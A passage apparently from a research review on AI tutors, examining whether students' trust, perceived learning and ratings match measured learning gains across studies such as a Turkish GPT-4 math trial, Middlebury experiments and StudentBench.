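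Weaker learners may plausibly notice fewer of a tutor's errors, but the evidence is mixed. In the pilot, students who rated their programming knowledge more highly were better at telling right advice from wrong, with a correlation of 0.37. In the larger experiment, Pitts and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04, and students who thought they knew more programming trusted the assistant very slightly more. Both studies relied on students' own ratings, and students who are bad at spotting errors may also be bad at judging how much they know. A programming test before the task would have been more informative.

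Some students in the cybersecurity course caught the tutor's mistakes. One said it was sometimes "blatantly incorrect" and needed correcting. Students who asked pointed questions may have found more of these errors, which would explain why Proactive students trusted the tutor less. But they may also have asked it harder questions. Tompkins and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign of the tutor's real limitations, because students who seemed to use it better did not rate it more favorably.

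Doing well can also lead students to trust the tutor. All the studies in the table that used an objective score measured trust after the task, when students may already have had a sense of how well they did. Someone who has just finished ten problems may give the tutor some of the credit, whether or not it helped. That would produce a positive correlation between trust and scores, even though the trust formed too late to affect the scores.

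Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to success. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, one group talked to an AI that tried to correct their chosen myth, another talked to an AI about something like cats and dogs, and a third read a passage. Both AI groups ended up trusting AI about half a point more, on a seven-point scale, than the group that read. The two AI groups' trust was about the same, even though average belief in the myth was still 86 out of 100 in the group that had discussed something else, compared with 51 in the group whose AI had tried to correct it. An experiment from before LLM tutors, *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans*, gave an on-screen tutor either a human voice or one of two computer-generated voices. The voice affected how much learners trusted the tutor but had no significant effect on how much they learned.

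Finally, trust may lead students to use a tutor more, and that use may help them learn. A later section covers the evidence on use, but the cybersecurity study gives this explanation little support. Tompkins and colleagues compared students who had two or more conversations with the tutor during a part of the course with those who had fewer. Their grades differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 2.1. However, students chose how much to use the tutor, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. If so, the tutor could have helped them without showing an advantage in this comparison.

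It makes sense for researchers to adjust for students' prior ability, because it comes before both trust and the final score, but adjusting for how much students use the tutor could hide a real benefit of trust. If trust helps only by getting students to ask more questions, trusting students will have no advantage over others who ask just as many.

Measuring trust before tutoring begins at least rules out the possibility that success with the tutor caused it. The pilot study measured students' general trust in AI for programming beforehand and found no significant correlation with how often they later accepted wrong recommendations. Their trust in the chatbot after the task did correlate with how often they had accepted wrong recommendations, at 0.44. Perhaps the relationship developed while students were using the chatbot. But the two questionnaires covered different things, and with only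 50 students, a correlation of up to about 0.28 for the earlier questionnaire would still have been non-significant.

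## How well learners judge what they have learned

Perceived learning is a learner's own estimate of how much they have learned. Asking students for this estimate seems more promising than asking whether they trust the tutor, because the question is at least about learning. If the estimates were accurate, a one-minute survey could replace many unaided tests.

Learners' estimates of how much they learned are somewhat informative. In one pair of experiments with ChatGPT, students whose scores improved more also reported learning more. But students with access to AI rated their learning higher than their scores justified, and in a large school trial students did worse on an exam without clearly noticing. However, in one group of college students, the average estimate of AI's effect on their scores was close to the measured effect.

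### Why easy study feels like learning

People can't inspect their own memory, so they judge what they know from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how smoothly they can follow an explanation. Psychologists use the term "fluency" for this ease of processing. Fluency is often a sensible cue, since a student who recalls a formula at once probably knows it better than one who struggles to remember it. But material can also feel easy for reasons unrelated to knowing it.

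Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, showed people pairs of words and asked them to predict whether they would recall the second word when given only the first. People were overconfident about pairs in which the words seem obviously related but the second is hard to recall from the first. For instance, someone who sees only "cat" may well think of "dog" rather than "kitten". The predictions go wrong because people can see the answer when they make them.

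When students read a worked solution, each line follows from the last, so it seems like something they could have written themselves. In an exam they get only the problem and have to work out the first step on their own. Students who study by reading clear solutions from a chatbot may therefore feel better prepared than they are.

Judging by fluency can also make good practice seem bad. Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down or cause more mistakes during practice, but improve what they remember later. Examples include spacing practice out, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. A student who has half forgotten a method and manages to reconstruct it will usually remember it better than one who rereads it, but reconstructing the method feels worse because the student notices the struggle. Soderstrom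 and Bjork describe experiments in which people preferred the less effective way of practicing even after trying both.

Difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Struggling with a confusing explanation is mostly a waste of time. Help that makes studying easier can still be good, since an explanation that clears up a real confusion also feels fluent, and the learner is then right to feel that they understand. According to Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, the danger is using AI in ways that bypass the struggle needed to acquire a skill.

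### Active classes and the feeling of learning

The best-known demonstration that students can misjudge a teaching method comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard that did not use AI. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the course. In the lectures, an experienced instructor explained the material and worked through problems. In the active classes, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor went over them.

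Every student had a lecture on one topic and an active class on another. Half had the active class for the first topic and half for the second, so a harder topic or a more generous group of raters could not explain the results. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. Their test scores were about half a standard deviation higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their ratings were about half a standard deviation lower.

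Fluency is a plausible explanation. A good lecturer makes physics look easy, while students in an active class keep running into things they don't understand. But other researchers have not always found such a reversal:

- *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in ratings. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. The researchers did not assign students to classes at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways.
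- In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, hospital residents scored 11 percentage points higher after active sessions, but their ratings of how much knowledge they had gained did not differ. In two of the sessions, only four or five people took the test after the lecture, so this is weak evidence.
- In a randomized trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that such advanced students may be better at evaluating their own learning.

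Harder teaching doesn't always feel less effective. But the Harvard result shows that students can rate the less effective of two methods higher, even when they have all tried both and take the test minutes later.

### A school trial in which students missed a loss

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI tutors that also asked students how much they had learned. This is the trial mentioned earlier that found lower exam scores after practice with GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students'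 grades.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot instructed to help with the problem on the screen. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the full answer.

The scores below are based on figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.

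| | Notes and textbook | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Unaided exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. Exam scores fell by 17 percent in relative terms with GPT Base, or about 5 percentage points (0.2 SD).

Students probably copied GPT Base's answers without taking in the reasoning, rather than learning wrong methods from it. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 percent of the time. But students did no worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. If they had been studying its solutions, the faulty ones should have hurt their exam performance more than the sound ones. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but that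 wouldn't help a student who only copies.

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the whole session and how well they had done on the exam. The GPT Base group's ratings did not differ clearly from those of students without AI on either question, even though its exam scores were lower. The GPT Tutor group rated its exam performance about 0.13 SD higher than students without AI did, although the two groups' scores were almost identical. It also rated the practice period as more useful. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

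This evidence is weaker than it first looks. The survey found no clear effect of GPT Base on perceived learning, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.08 SD, so students may have sensed much of a 0.2 SD loss without the survey detecting it. The question also covered the whole session, including the teacher's review, which was the same for everyone. Finally, the calculations for these ratings ignore similarities between students in the same class, even though whole classes received the same tutor. Accounting for those similarities might make the GPT Tutor group's overconfidence statistically unclear as well.

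Students in the GPT Base group also couldn't see the loss directly, because they didn't know how they would have done on the exam if they had practiced from the textbook. If the school had relied on the survey, it would have had no reason to investigate, because students with GPT Base reported feeling about as well taught as everyone else.

Bastani and colleagues also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with students without AI, the GPT Base group offered about 2.2 minutes more and the GPT Tutor group about 3.7 minutes more. Both tools raised scores on problems much like those in the exam, so students who wanted a better grade had good reason to give up time for them, and their offers need not reflect a misjudgment.

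### Ratings that follow learning but run too high

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting compared perceived learning with measured gains more directly in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024). In two laboratory experiments, they taught basic Python to 176 students at a German university, most of whom had never used the language. Students took a 20-question coding test, spent 45 minutes on short lessons with exercises, took a second test with matching questions, and then rated their learning progress on a five-point scale. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT during the lessons but not during the tests.

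In the first experiment, students with ChatGPT answered 5.4 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, while those without it gained 4.8. In the second experiment, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2, respectively. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Students with ChatGPT nevertheless felt they had learned more. Among students with the same measured gain, those with access rated their learning 0.34 points higher (p = .044). Lehmann and colleagues also found that each additional question students learned to solve was associated with a rating about 0.15 points higher. Access to ChatGPT therefore raised ratings by about as much as learning to solve two more questions, which is a lot compared with the average gain of about five.

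The size of this inflation is very uncertain. The estimate has a 95 percent interval of 0.01 to 0.66 points and comes from one of several exploratory analyses. The link between ratings and measured gains is much more certain. Together, these results suggest that ratings might help a teacher find which students are learning more from the same tutor, but might mislead someone comparing a class that has an AI tutor with one that doesn't.

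How the students used ChatGPT may explain the inflation. About 54 percent of their messages asked for a solution to an exercise and 24 percent asked for an explanation. In the first experiment, the laboratory's software accidentally blocked copying and pasting. Once students could copy and paste, they sent more messages and asked for many more solutions, but not for more explanations. In the second experiment, 42 percent of the messages requesting a solution came before the student had attempted the exercise.

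The number of exercises students complete does not fully explain how much they think they have learned. A student who gets through 18 exercises in 45 minutes will probably feel that things are going well, regardless of who wrote the code, but Lehmann and colleagues found no sign that completing more exercises raised perceived learning once they accounted for the measured gain. Not all students overestimated what they had learned. Two wrote that they had learned nothing because they had relied too much on ChatGPT.

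### Lower frustration and higher engagement

Students sometimes report how a tutor felt to use without being asked how much they learned. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment in which Patrick Bassner and colleagues gave 275 students a programming task. Some had an AI tutor called Iris, which gave hints but withheld full solutions. Others had unrestricted ChatGPT, and a third group had only ordinary web resources.

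Both AI groups scored higher on the task and reported less frustration and mental effort, but neither did clearly better on measures of conceptual understanding or code reading. A student judging by ease would have had good reason to prefer AI for the task, but would have been wrong to think it also improved their understanding.

The university's summary adds that unrestricted ChatGPT creates a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker learning. This goes further than the results, which showed no significant differences in understanding. But only the hint-based tutor increased intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake. More motivated students may learn more later if they go on to study more, but a single task can't show that.

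*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, which compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes among 194 Harvard physics students. With the tutor, students spent less time, learned more according to their test scores, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. KQED reports that they learned more than twice as much.

This shows that effective teaching doesn't have to feel unpleasant. The researchers built the tutor to follow the same teaching practices as the classes, not simply to give answers, and students still liked it. But feeling engaged and motivated is different from judging how much one has learned. A student can find a session gripping and still wonder whether they could solve the problems alone.

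The comparison with an active class was also unusually favorable to the AI tutor's ratings. Deslauriers and colleagues, who included Kestin, had found that Harvard physics students underrated active classes. If the same is true of how engaged students feel, a tutor could get higher ratings than an active class without being especially appealing to students. Students might have learned more from the tutor than from a polished lecture and still rated it lower.

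### College students who estimated AI's effect correctly

The strongest evidence that students can judge AI accurately comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American liberal arts college, for what they advertised only as a study on learning. At the first session, each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in randomly chosen computer labs could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open, while the others could use the web but not AI.

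Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they returned to take a ten-question test and write another essay on the same topic, again without help. They had not known there would be more tests, and none reported studying in between.

Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). Some of the first advantage may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the test rules. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the first effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. If AI had no effect, a difference as large as 3.9 points could still arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The AI group also wrote better unaided essays a week later, by 0.24 SD.

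After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. The difference between the two estimates is the effect each student believed AI had, or would have had, on their score.

| | Students without AI | Students allowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of own score | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Estimate for the other condition | 63.3% | 34.2% |
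| Implied effect of AI | 25.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Measured effect of AI | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

Students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their scores by more than six times the measured effect. Some may have been thinking of homework, where AI can supply the answers, but here it could only have helped them study. The estimates from students who had been allowed to use AI were off by less than one point on average.

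The students' average estimate of how much AI helped them still looks accurate after accounting for the students who were allowed AI but did not use it, about a third of the group. These students would probably have answered zero, which would lower the average. If all of them did, the average among users would have been about 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 points by which Contractor and Reyes estimate that AI raised users' scores.

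A better reason for caution is that the measured effect is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 8 points. The average guess of 3.0 points is close to the best estimate of 3.9, but this may be partly luck, since the true effect could plausibly be a few points higher or lower. Students without AI expected 25.5 points, which is far outside the interval.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 just after the learning period. Among those without AI, the average rating rose from 1.6 to 4.8. It rose by almost exactly as much among those allowed to use AI, although they later scored 7.2 points higher on the test. A survey with only this question would not have shown the benefit of AI, just as the survey in the Turkish school did not show the harm of GPT Base.

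Students with AI also did not feel more skilled or effective. They enjoyed the task more, by about 0.6 points out of 10, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Greater enjoyment does not seem to have led them to think they knew more, which is some evidence of good judgment.

### Explaining and delegating

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the users by whether the AI had worked with them, for example by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's results differed from those of students without AI.

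| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First test | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work for the student | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated to ChatGPT submitted by far the best essays while they had it, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without it. The drop is not surprising, since software that detects AI writing classified 86 percent of the text in their first essays as AI-generated.

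These comparisons are suggestive at best. The 9 percent who delegated were only about six students, and their lower test score a week later could easily be due to chance. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who had it write their essays may have cared less about the topic and might have learned little without AI too. The pattern does agree with several other experiments that Contractor and Reyes cite, in which researchers steered learners toward using AI for help instead of answers.

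How students used AI also helps explain why access to it improved scores at Middlebury but not in the Turkish school. At Middlebury, the most common use of ChatGPT was to explain concepts. In Turkey, most students who opened GPT Base copied in the question or asked for the answer.

Students seem to understand this distinction in general. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 55 percent of the students whose answers they could analyze said that it depends on how people use it. Many named explanations as the benefit and shortcuts as the harm. But students who know that shortcuts are harmful may not recognize their own. According to the logs, 29 percent of the students allowed AI asked ChatGPT to draft text, but only 17 percent reported it in a survey a week later. The gap was smaller for explanations, which 56 percent asked for and 46 percent reported. Some students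 may have forgotten or been embarrassed, and others may not have thought of what they did as having AI write for them.

### An accurate average can hide inaccurate individuals

The two averages, 3.0 and 3.9 points, are close, but this doesn't show that any particular student judged their own learning correctly.

| Student | Actual effect of AI on score | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, asked for explanations | +14 points | −4 points |
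| Ben, asked for explanations | +10 points | 0 points |
| Chloe, had AI do the work | −2 points | +8 points |
| Dev, had AI do the work | −6 points | +12 points |
| Average | +4 points | +4 points |

These students' average estimate of how much AI helped them is exactly right, but each student's own estimate is off by at least 10 points, and those who benefited least think they benefited most. A developer who used these estimates to decide which kind of help to offer would remove the explanations and keep having the AI do students' work for them.

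There is no reason to think that the Middlebury students were this badly wrong. But the published averages can't rule it out, because nobody can measure AI's effect on a single student's score. Ana studies either with AI or without it, and her score under the other condition is unknown. Researchers can only estimate effects for groups, though they could learn more by checking whether groups that benefit more, such as students who ask for explanations, also think AI helped them more.

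Researchers can check whether each student knows their own score. The Middlebury students misjudged theirs even on average. Both groups thought they had answered about 37 or 38 percent of the questions correctly, but the true average was 51 percent. Students allowed AI also guessed that they would have scored 34.2 percent without it, whereas students who studied without AI scored about 50 percent. The students allowed AI underestimated both scores by roughly the same amount, so the errors canceled when one estimate was subtracted from the other.

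This isn't necessarily luck, because a student who is generally pessimistic about tests will guess low in both cases but may still have a good sense of the difference. But the results give schools and developers little reason to replace a test with students' estimates of their scores.

### When perceptions mislead

The experiments differ in what students judged and when, as well as in the tutors.

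| Study | What students judged | When | Agreement with test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues | How much they had learned | Right after class | Opposite direction |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Learning and exam performance | Right after the exam | Missed a loss |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Learning and exam performance | Right after the exam | Overrated exam performance |
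| Lehmann and colleagues | Learning progress | Right after the test | Followed gains, but too high with AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Knowledge of the topic | Right after studying | Missed a gain |
| Contractor and Reyes | Effect of AI on their score | A week later, after a test | Close on average for those allowed AI |

Students can misjudge what they have learned even when an AI tutor withholds answers. GPT Tutor withheld its solutions, and students who used it still thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Much of the evidence, however, fits a pattern in which perceptions mislead when AI gives answers and are accurate when it gives hints or explanations. GPT Base mostly gave answers, as did ChatGPT in the Python experiments, and students overrated what they had learned or failed to notice a loss. The Harvard tutor followed good teaching practices, and both students' feelings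 and their scores favored it.

Students may have judged their learning by how well practice went. The GPT Tutor group scored 65 percent on the practice problems, more than twice the score of students without AI, and then took an exam on very similar problems. After that, most people would expect to have done well. If so, hints can mislead students as much as answers can, as long as the hints raise practice scores without teaching anything that lasts. Students' ratings would match their learning when practice went better because they understood more. This explanation fits most of the results, but no one has tested it directly, and it doesn't explain why Middlebury students with AI did not rate their knowledge higher.

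Timing may also matter. The only accurate estimates came a week after studying, when the ease of the first session had faded and students had just tried to answer questions and write an essay on their own. Students in the Turkish school and the Python experiments also gave their ratings after an unaided test, but they took it immediately after practice and their ratings were inaccurate. A week's delay wasn't enough for the Middlebury students who had not experienced studying the topic with AI. They took the same delayed test and were still wrong by more than 20 points.

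Familiarity with AI might help too. More than 80 percent of Middlebury students already used it, while the Turkish trial took place in fall 2023, when chatbots were still new (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). However, experience doesn't always correct people's judgment. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of experienced software developers who expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 percent. Afterward, they still believed they had been about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower.

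Finally, the Middlebury students answered a different question, which may be a better one. A student asked "How much did you learn?" can answer by thinking back over the session and reporting how it felt. To answer "How many questions would you have got right without AI?", students have to think about a specific test and what the AI contributed to it. To find out whether this question is better, researchers could ask students both questions, some right after practice and the rest a week later, and compare the answers with scores from randomly assigned groups with and without the tutor.

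## Whether the tutors people rate highest teach the most

Developers choosing a model for an AI tutor, and schools choosing between two products, often pick the one with the higher average rating. This can work even if individual learners are poor judges, because their overestimates and underestimates may cancel out in the average. It fails if one of the tutors leads nearly everyone to overestimate what they have learned.

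Researchers rely on ratings too. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) looked at ten recent papers that tested LLM systems with real students, all from a leading language technology association, in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning. There is little direct evidence on whether the highest-rated AI tutors teach the most, but there is a lot on human teachers, whom university students have rated for decades.

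### Student ratings of human teachers

Researchers usually test these ratings in a large course with several sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same final exam. They check whether the sections with higher-rated teachers get higher exam scores. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43, which universities long cited as evidence that ratings reflect learning.

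Bob Uttl and colleagues re-examined this evidence in a 2017 meta-analysis and found that the strong correlations came mostly from small studies, while larger studies showed little or no correlation. In a course with ten sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be the ones that found strong correlations by chance. Uttl and colleagues calculated that ratings explain at most 1 percent of the variation in learning, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

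The difference between these estimates matters to anyone who chooses teachers by their ratings. Suppose a department picks the higher-rated of two teachers. If the correlation is 0.43, it will pick the one who teaches more about 64 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.1, it will do so about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Another weakness of many such studies is that students often choose their teachers. Scott Carrell and James West avoided this problem in a 2010 study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, gives every section the same exams and requires everyone to take certain follow-on courses. Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get higher ratings, but their students then did worse in the more advanced courses. The effects were small. A professor one standard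 deviation better than average at raising introductory scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Carrell and West suggest that some professors may have taught narrowly to the exam, or that students who found the first course easy may have developed worse study habits. Bocconi University in Milan also assigned students at random, and a 2014 study there by Michela Braga and colleagues found that teachers who did more for students' later performance got lower ratings. Ratings also varied with the weather.

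The psychologist Herbert Marsh has defended student ratings as reliable, because a teacher's ratings stay fairly stable over time. He has also argued that good teaching has several dimensions, not all of which show up in exam scores. These are good reasons to ask students whether a teacher is organized or treats them with respect, but weaker reasons to use ratings as a measure of learning, since students could agree year after year that an undemanding teacher is excellent.

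A better defense is that a correlation is hard to find in studies of a single course. The teachers usually share a syllabus and a textbook, so their students may learn similar amounts, and the average score of a small class is noisy. Even if ratings can't be used to rank ten competent calculus teachers, they might still help identify one whom nobody can understand.

AI developers began by collecting similar opinions. In 2024, Google introduced LearnLM-Tutor, a version of its Gemini model trained for teaching, and reported that educators and learners preferred it to a Gemini model that had only been instructed to tutor, on several aspects of teaching. These preferences did not show that anyone learned more from it. Google's later trial with Eedi Labs used a newer model, so it can't show whether the tutor that raters preferred in 2024 taught more.

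### AI and human tutors on the GRE

*StudentBench* reports both learning gains and judgments of teaching quality for about a dozen AI tutors. Researchers at the company Handshake AI ran the study in summer 2026 with 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each person took a 27-question test modeled on the GRE, in either math or verbal reasoning, and reviewed their mistakes. They then spent an hour in a randomly assigned condition and took a second unaided test with new questions.

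Most participants chatted with an AI tutor without knowing which model it was. Others had a video call with an expert human tutor, and a control group watched unrelated videos. The control group improved by 7.8 percentage points, perhaps because they had reviewed their mistakes and become familiar with the test. AI tutoring added 6.2 points to this, and human tutoring added 7.0.

The researchers concluded that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. They had decided to treat any difference smaller than 0.25 SD, or about 4.1 points, as too small to matter. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 2.2 points in favor of human tutors to 1.0 in favor of AI, so it fell within that margin. But the margin is generous, since 4.1 points is two-thirds of what AI tutoring added.

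The result is also stronger for math than for verbal reasoning, where human tutors did better by 2.2 points and the test did not establish equivalence. There were only nine human tutors in each subject. The combined result still held with any one of them left out, but a simpler check, unadjusted for starting scores, failed to establish equivalence in either subject.

Six of the 12 AI tutors used in both subjects passed the equivalence test individually. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost less than 7 cents per session. But its interval extends to 3.9 points worse than human tutoring, so it could provide less than half the benefit of a human tutor and still count as equivalent.

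These results also come from paid adults who spent an hour preparing for one exam and were tested immediately afterward. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a less favorable study, which found that teaching math with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

### Expert preferences and learning gains

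In a separate part of *StudentBench*, 51 expert GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons of AI-written lesson plans. Each time, an expert saw a student's marked test and two plans, with the models' names hidden. The expert judged which plan was better on eight criteria, such as whether it addressed the student's mistakes, divided the time sensibly and gave correct answers to its practice problems.

This tests whether experts prefer the tutors that teach the most, not whether learners trust those tutors. The experts also judged only the written plans and practice problems, not the hour of conversation that followed.

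Experts' preferences clearly separated most of the models, but learning gains did not. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and a test found no clear evidence that the 12 tutors differed (p = .755, corrected for three such tests). The researchers note that some models ranked low for quality still produced gains comparable to those from human tutors. Experts generally favored Anthropic's Claude Opus models, one of which had the highest average gain of the 12 and another the third lowest.

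*StudentBench* does not report a correlation between the experts' rankings and the gains, but it includes another measure of teaching quality for which the correlation is easy to calculate. The researchers wrote six rules to detect signs of good teaching in a transcript, such as the tutor asking the student to explain their reasoning or to try a problem early on. A tutor's score is the percentage of its sessions that match each rule, averaged over the six rules.

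| Tutor | Average learning gain (points) | Teaching-behavior score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 89 |
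| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 66 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 61 |

The rank correlation between the two columns for the AI tutors is −0.01. Human tutors scored lowest, but they were speaking rather than typing, and rules for detecting long written explanations may not suit speech.

These data are too noisy to show that judgments of teaching quality are useless. With only 12 tutors, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The tutors' average gains have an SD of 1.3 points, but each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the SD would be about 1.2 even if all 12 taught equally well.

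Most of the differences in the middle column could therefore be due to chance. The best estimate from these figures is that the tutors' true effects have an SD of only about 0.6 points. If so, even a perfect ranking of the tutors by how well they teach would correlate with the measured gains at only about 0.4. Defenders of student ratings raise the same problem about calculus teachers.

The ranking may not matter much to a developer choosing among these 12 models, because the best and worst probably teach about equally well in an hour. But the results don't show whether experts could spot a tutor that teaches badly, since there may not have been one among the 12. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two tutors would take about 900 learners per tutor, and *StudentBench* had 150 to 180.

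Students could press a button to dispute the AI's answer to a practice problem, and they did so less often with the tutors whose practice problems experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the experts did pick up on a real difference between tutors. Students disputed about 11 percent of the math answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor, yet its students' average gain was only 0.8 points below the mean for the 12 tutors. Wrong answers may do little harm when students notice them, or an hour may be too short for the harm to show.

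Students' activity was no better at predicting which tutor taught the most. Within the math sessions, students who received faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right had larger gains. The researchers suspect that speed partly explains why models ranked low for quality did well. But across the 12 tutors, the rank correlation with gains was −0.01 for reply time and 0.20 for messages. Students who get many practice problems right may also simply be learning quickly, regardless of how fast the tutor replies.

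After the session but before the second test, *StudentBench* also asked everyone with an AI tutor to rate how helpful the conversation had been for their learning, from 1 to 5. This rating measures perceived usefulness rather than trust, and the researchers do not report whether it was related to gains. Their published data include 2,139 AI sessions, which is enough to estimate the correlation between learners' ratings and gains to within about 0.04. That correlation would not settle whether the higher-rated tutors teach more, because there are only 12 tutors and their gains are similar.

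The main analysis also leaves out 186 AI sessions in which students hardly took part. This removed 3 percent of otherwise eligible sessions for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15 percent for Claude Opus 5. Putting almost all of them back barely changed the overall comparison with human tutors. But outside a paid study, students can much more easily drop a tutor they dislike, and ratings might help predict which tutors they will drop.

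### Teachers' ratings and students' likes

Experts and learners can also disagree. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 university students learning English. Three automated systems commented on the students' language errors, one by filling in fixed templates and two by using an LLM to write the comments. Students could like or dislike each comment, and four experienced teachers rated a sample of 581 comments for quality.

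On average, the teachers gave 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students liked, 3.83 to those they disliked and 4.04 to those they viewed without rating. The differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .0625). Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' likes measure fundamentally different things.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The difference is in the direction one would expect if students and teachers partly agreed, and the whole study had only about 45 dislikes, so the comparison was unlikely to detect moderate agreement. The teachers did not agree very well with one another either. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so students could hardly be expected to match their ratings closely.

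Someone choosing between the three systems would care more about averages than about single comments, and the result on averages depends on how one counts the likes.

| System | Teachers' average rating, general sample | Likes as a share of likes and dislikes | Likes per 100 comments viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LLM | 4.51 | 95.2% | 2.7 |
| LLM with separate edits | 4.36 | 93.1% | 2.5 |
| Templates | 3.14 | 90.0% | 3.1 |

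The share of students' ratings that were likes put the systems in the same order as the teachers' ranking, but likes per comment viewed put the teachers' least favorite system first. Neither ordering is reliable, because students rated only about 3 percent of the comments they viewed, and ten heavy users supplied a large part of those ratings. Still, a developer who looked only at a dashboard of likes could easily have picked either an LLM system or the templates, depending on whether the dashboard divided likes by ratings or by comments viewed.

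Nobody tested the students' English before and after, so we can't tell whether the teachers or the students were better judges of which comments taught the most. About half of the students never opened the feedback, so they can't have learned from it, however good it was. For this reason, Niousha, Smith and colleagues argue in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* that evaluations should also measure what students do with a tutor's feedback, and apply the idea to 10,235 code submissions from a programming course.

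### The claim that satisfying tutors teach less

Kobler and colleagues propose a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features that make students rate an AI tutor highly may also make it teach less. If they are right, a developer who uses ratings to select or train a tutor would make it worse at teaching.

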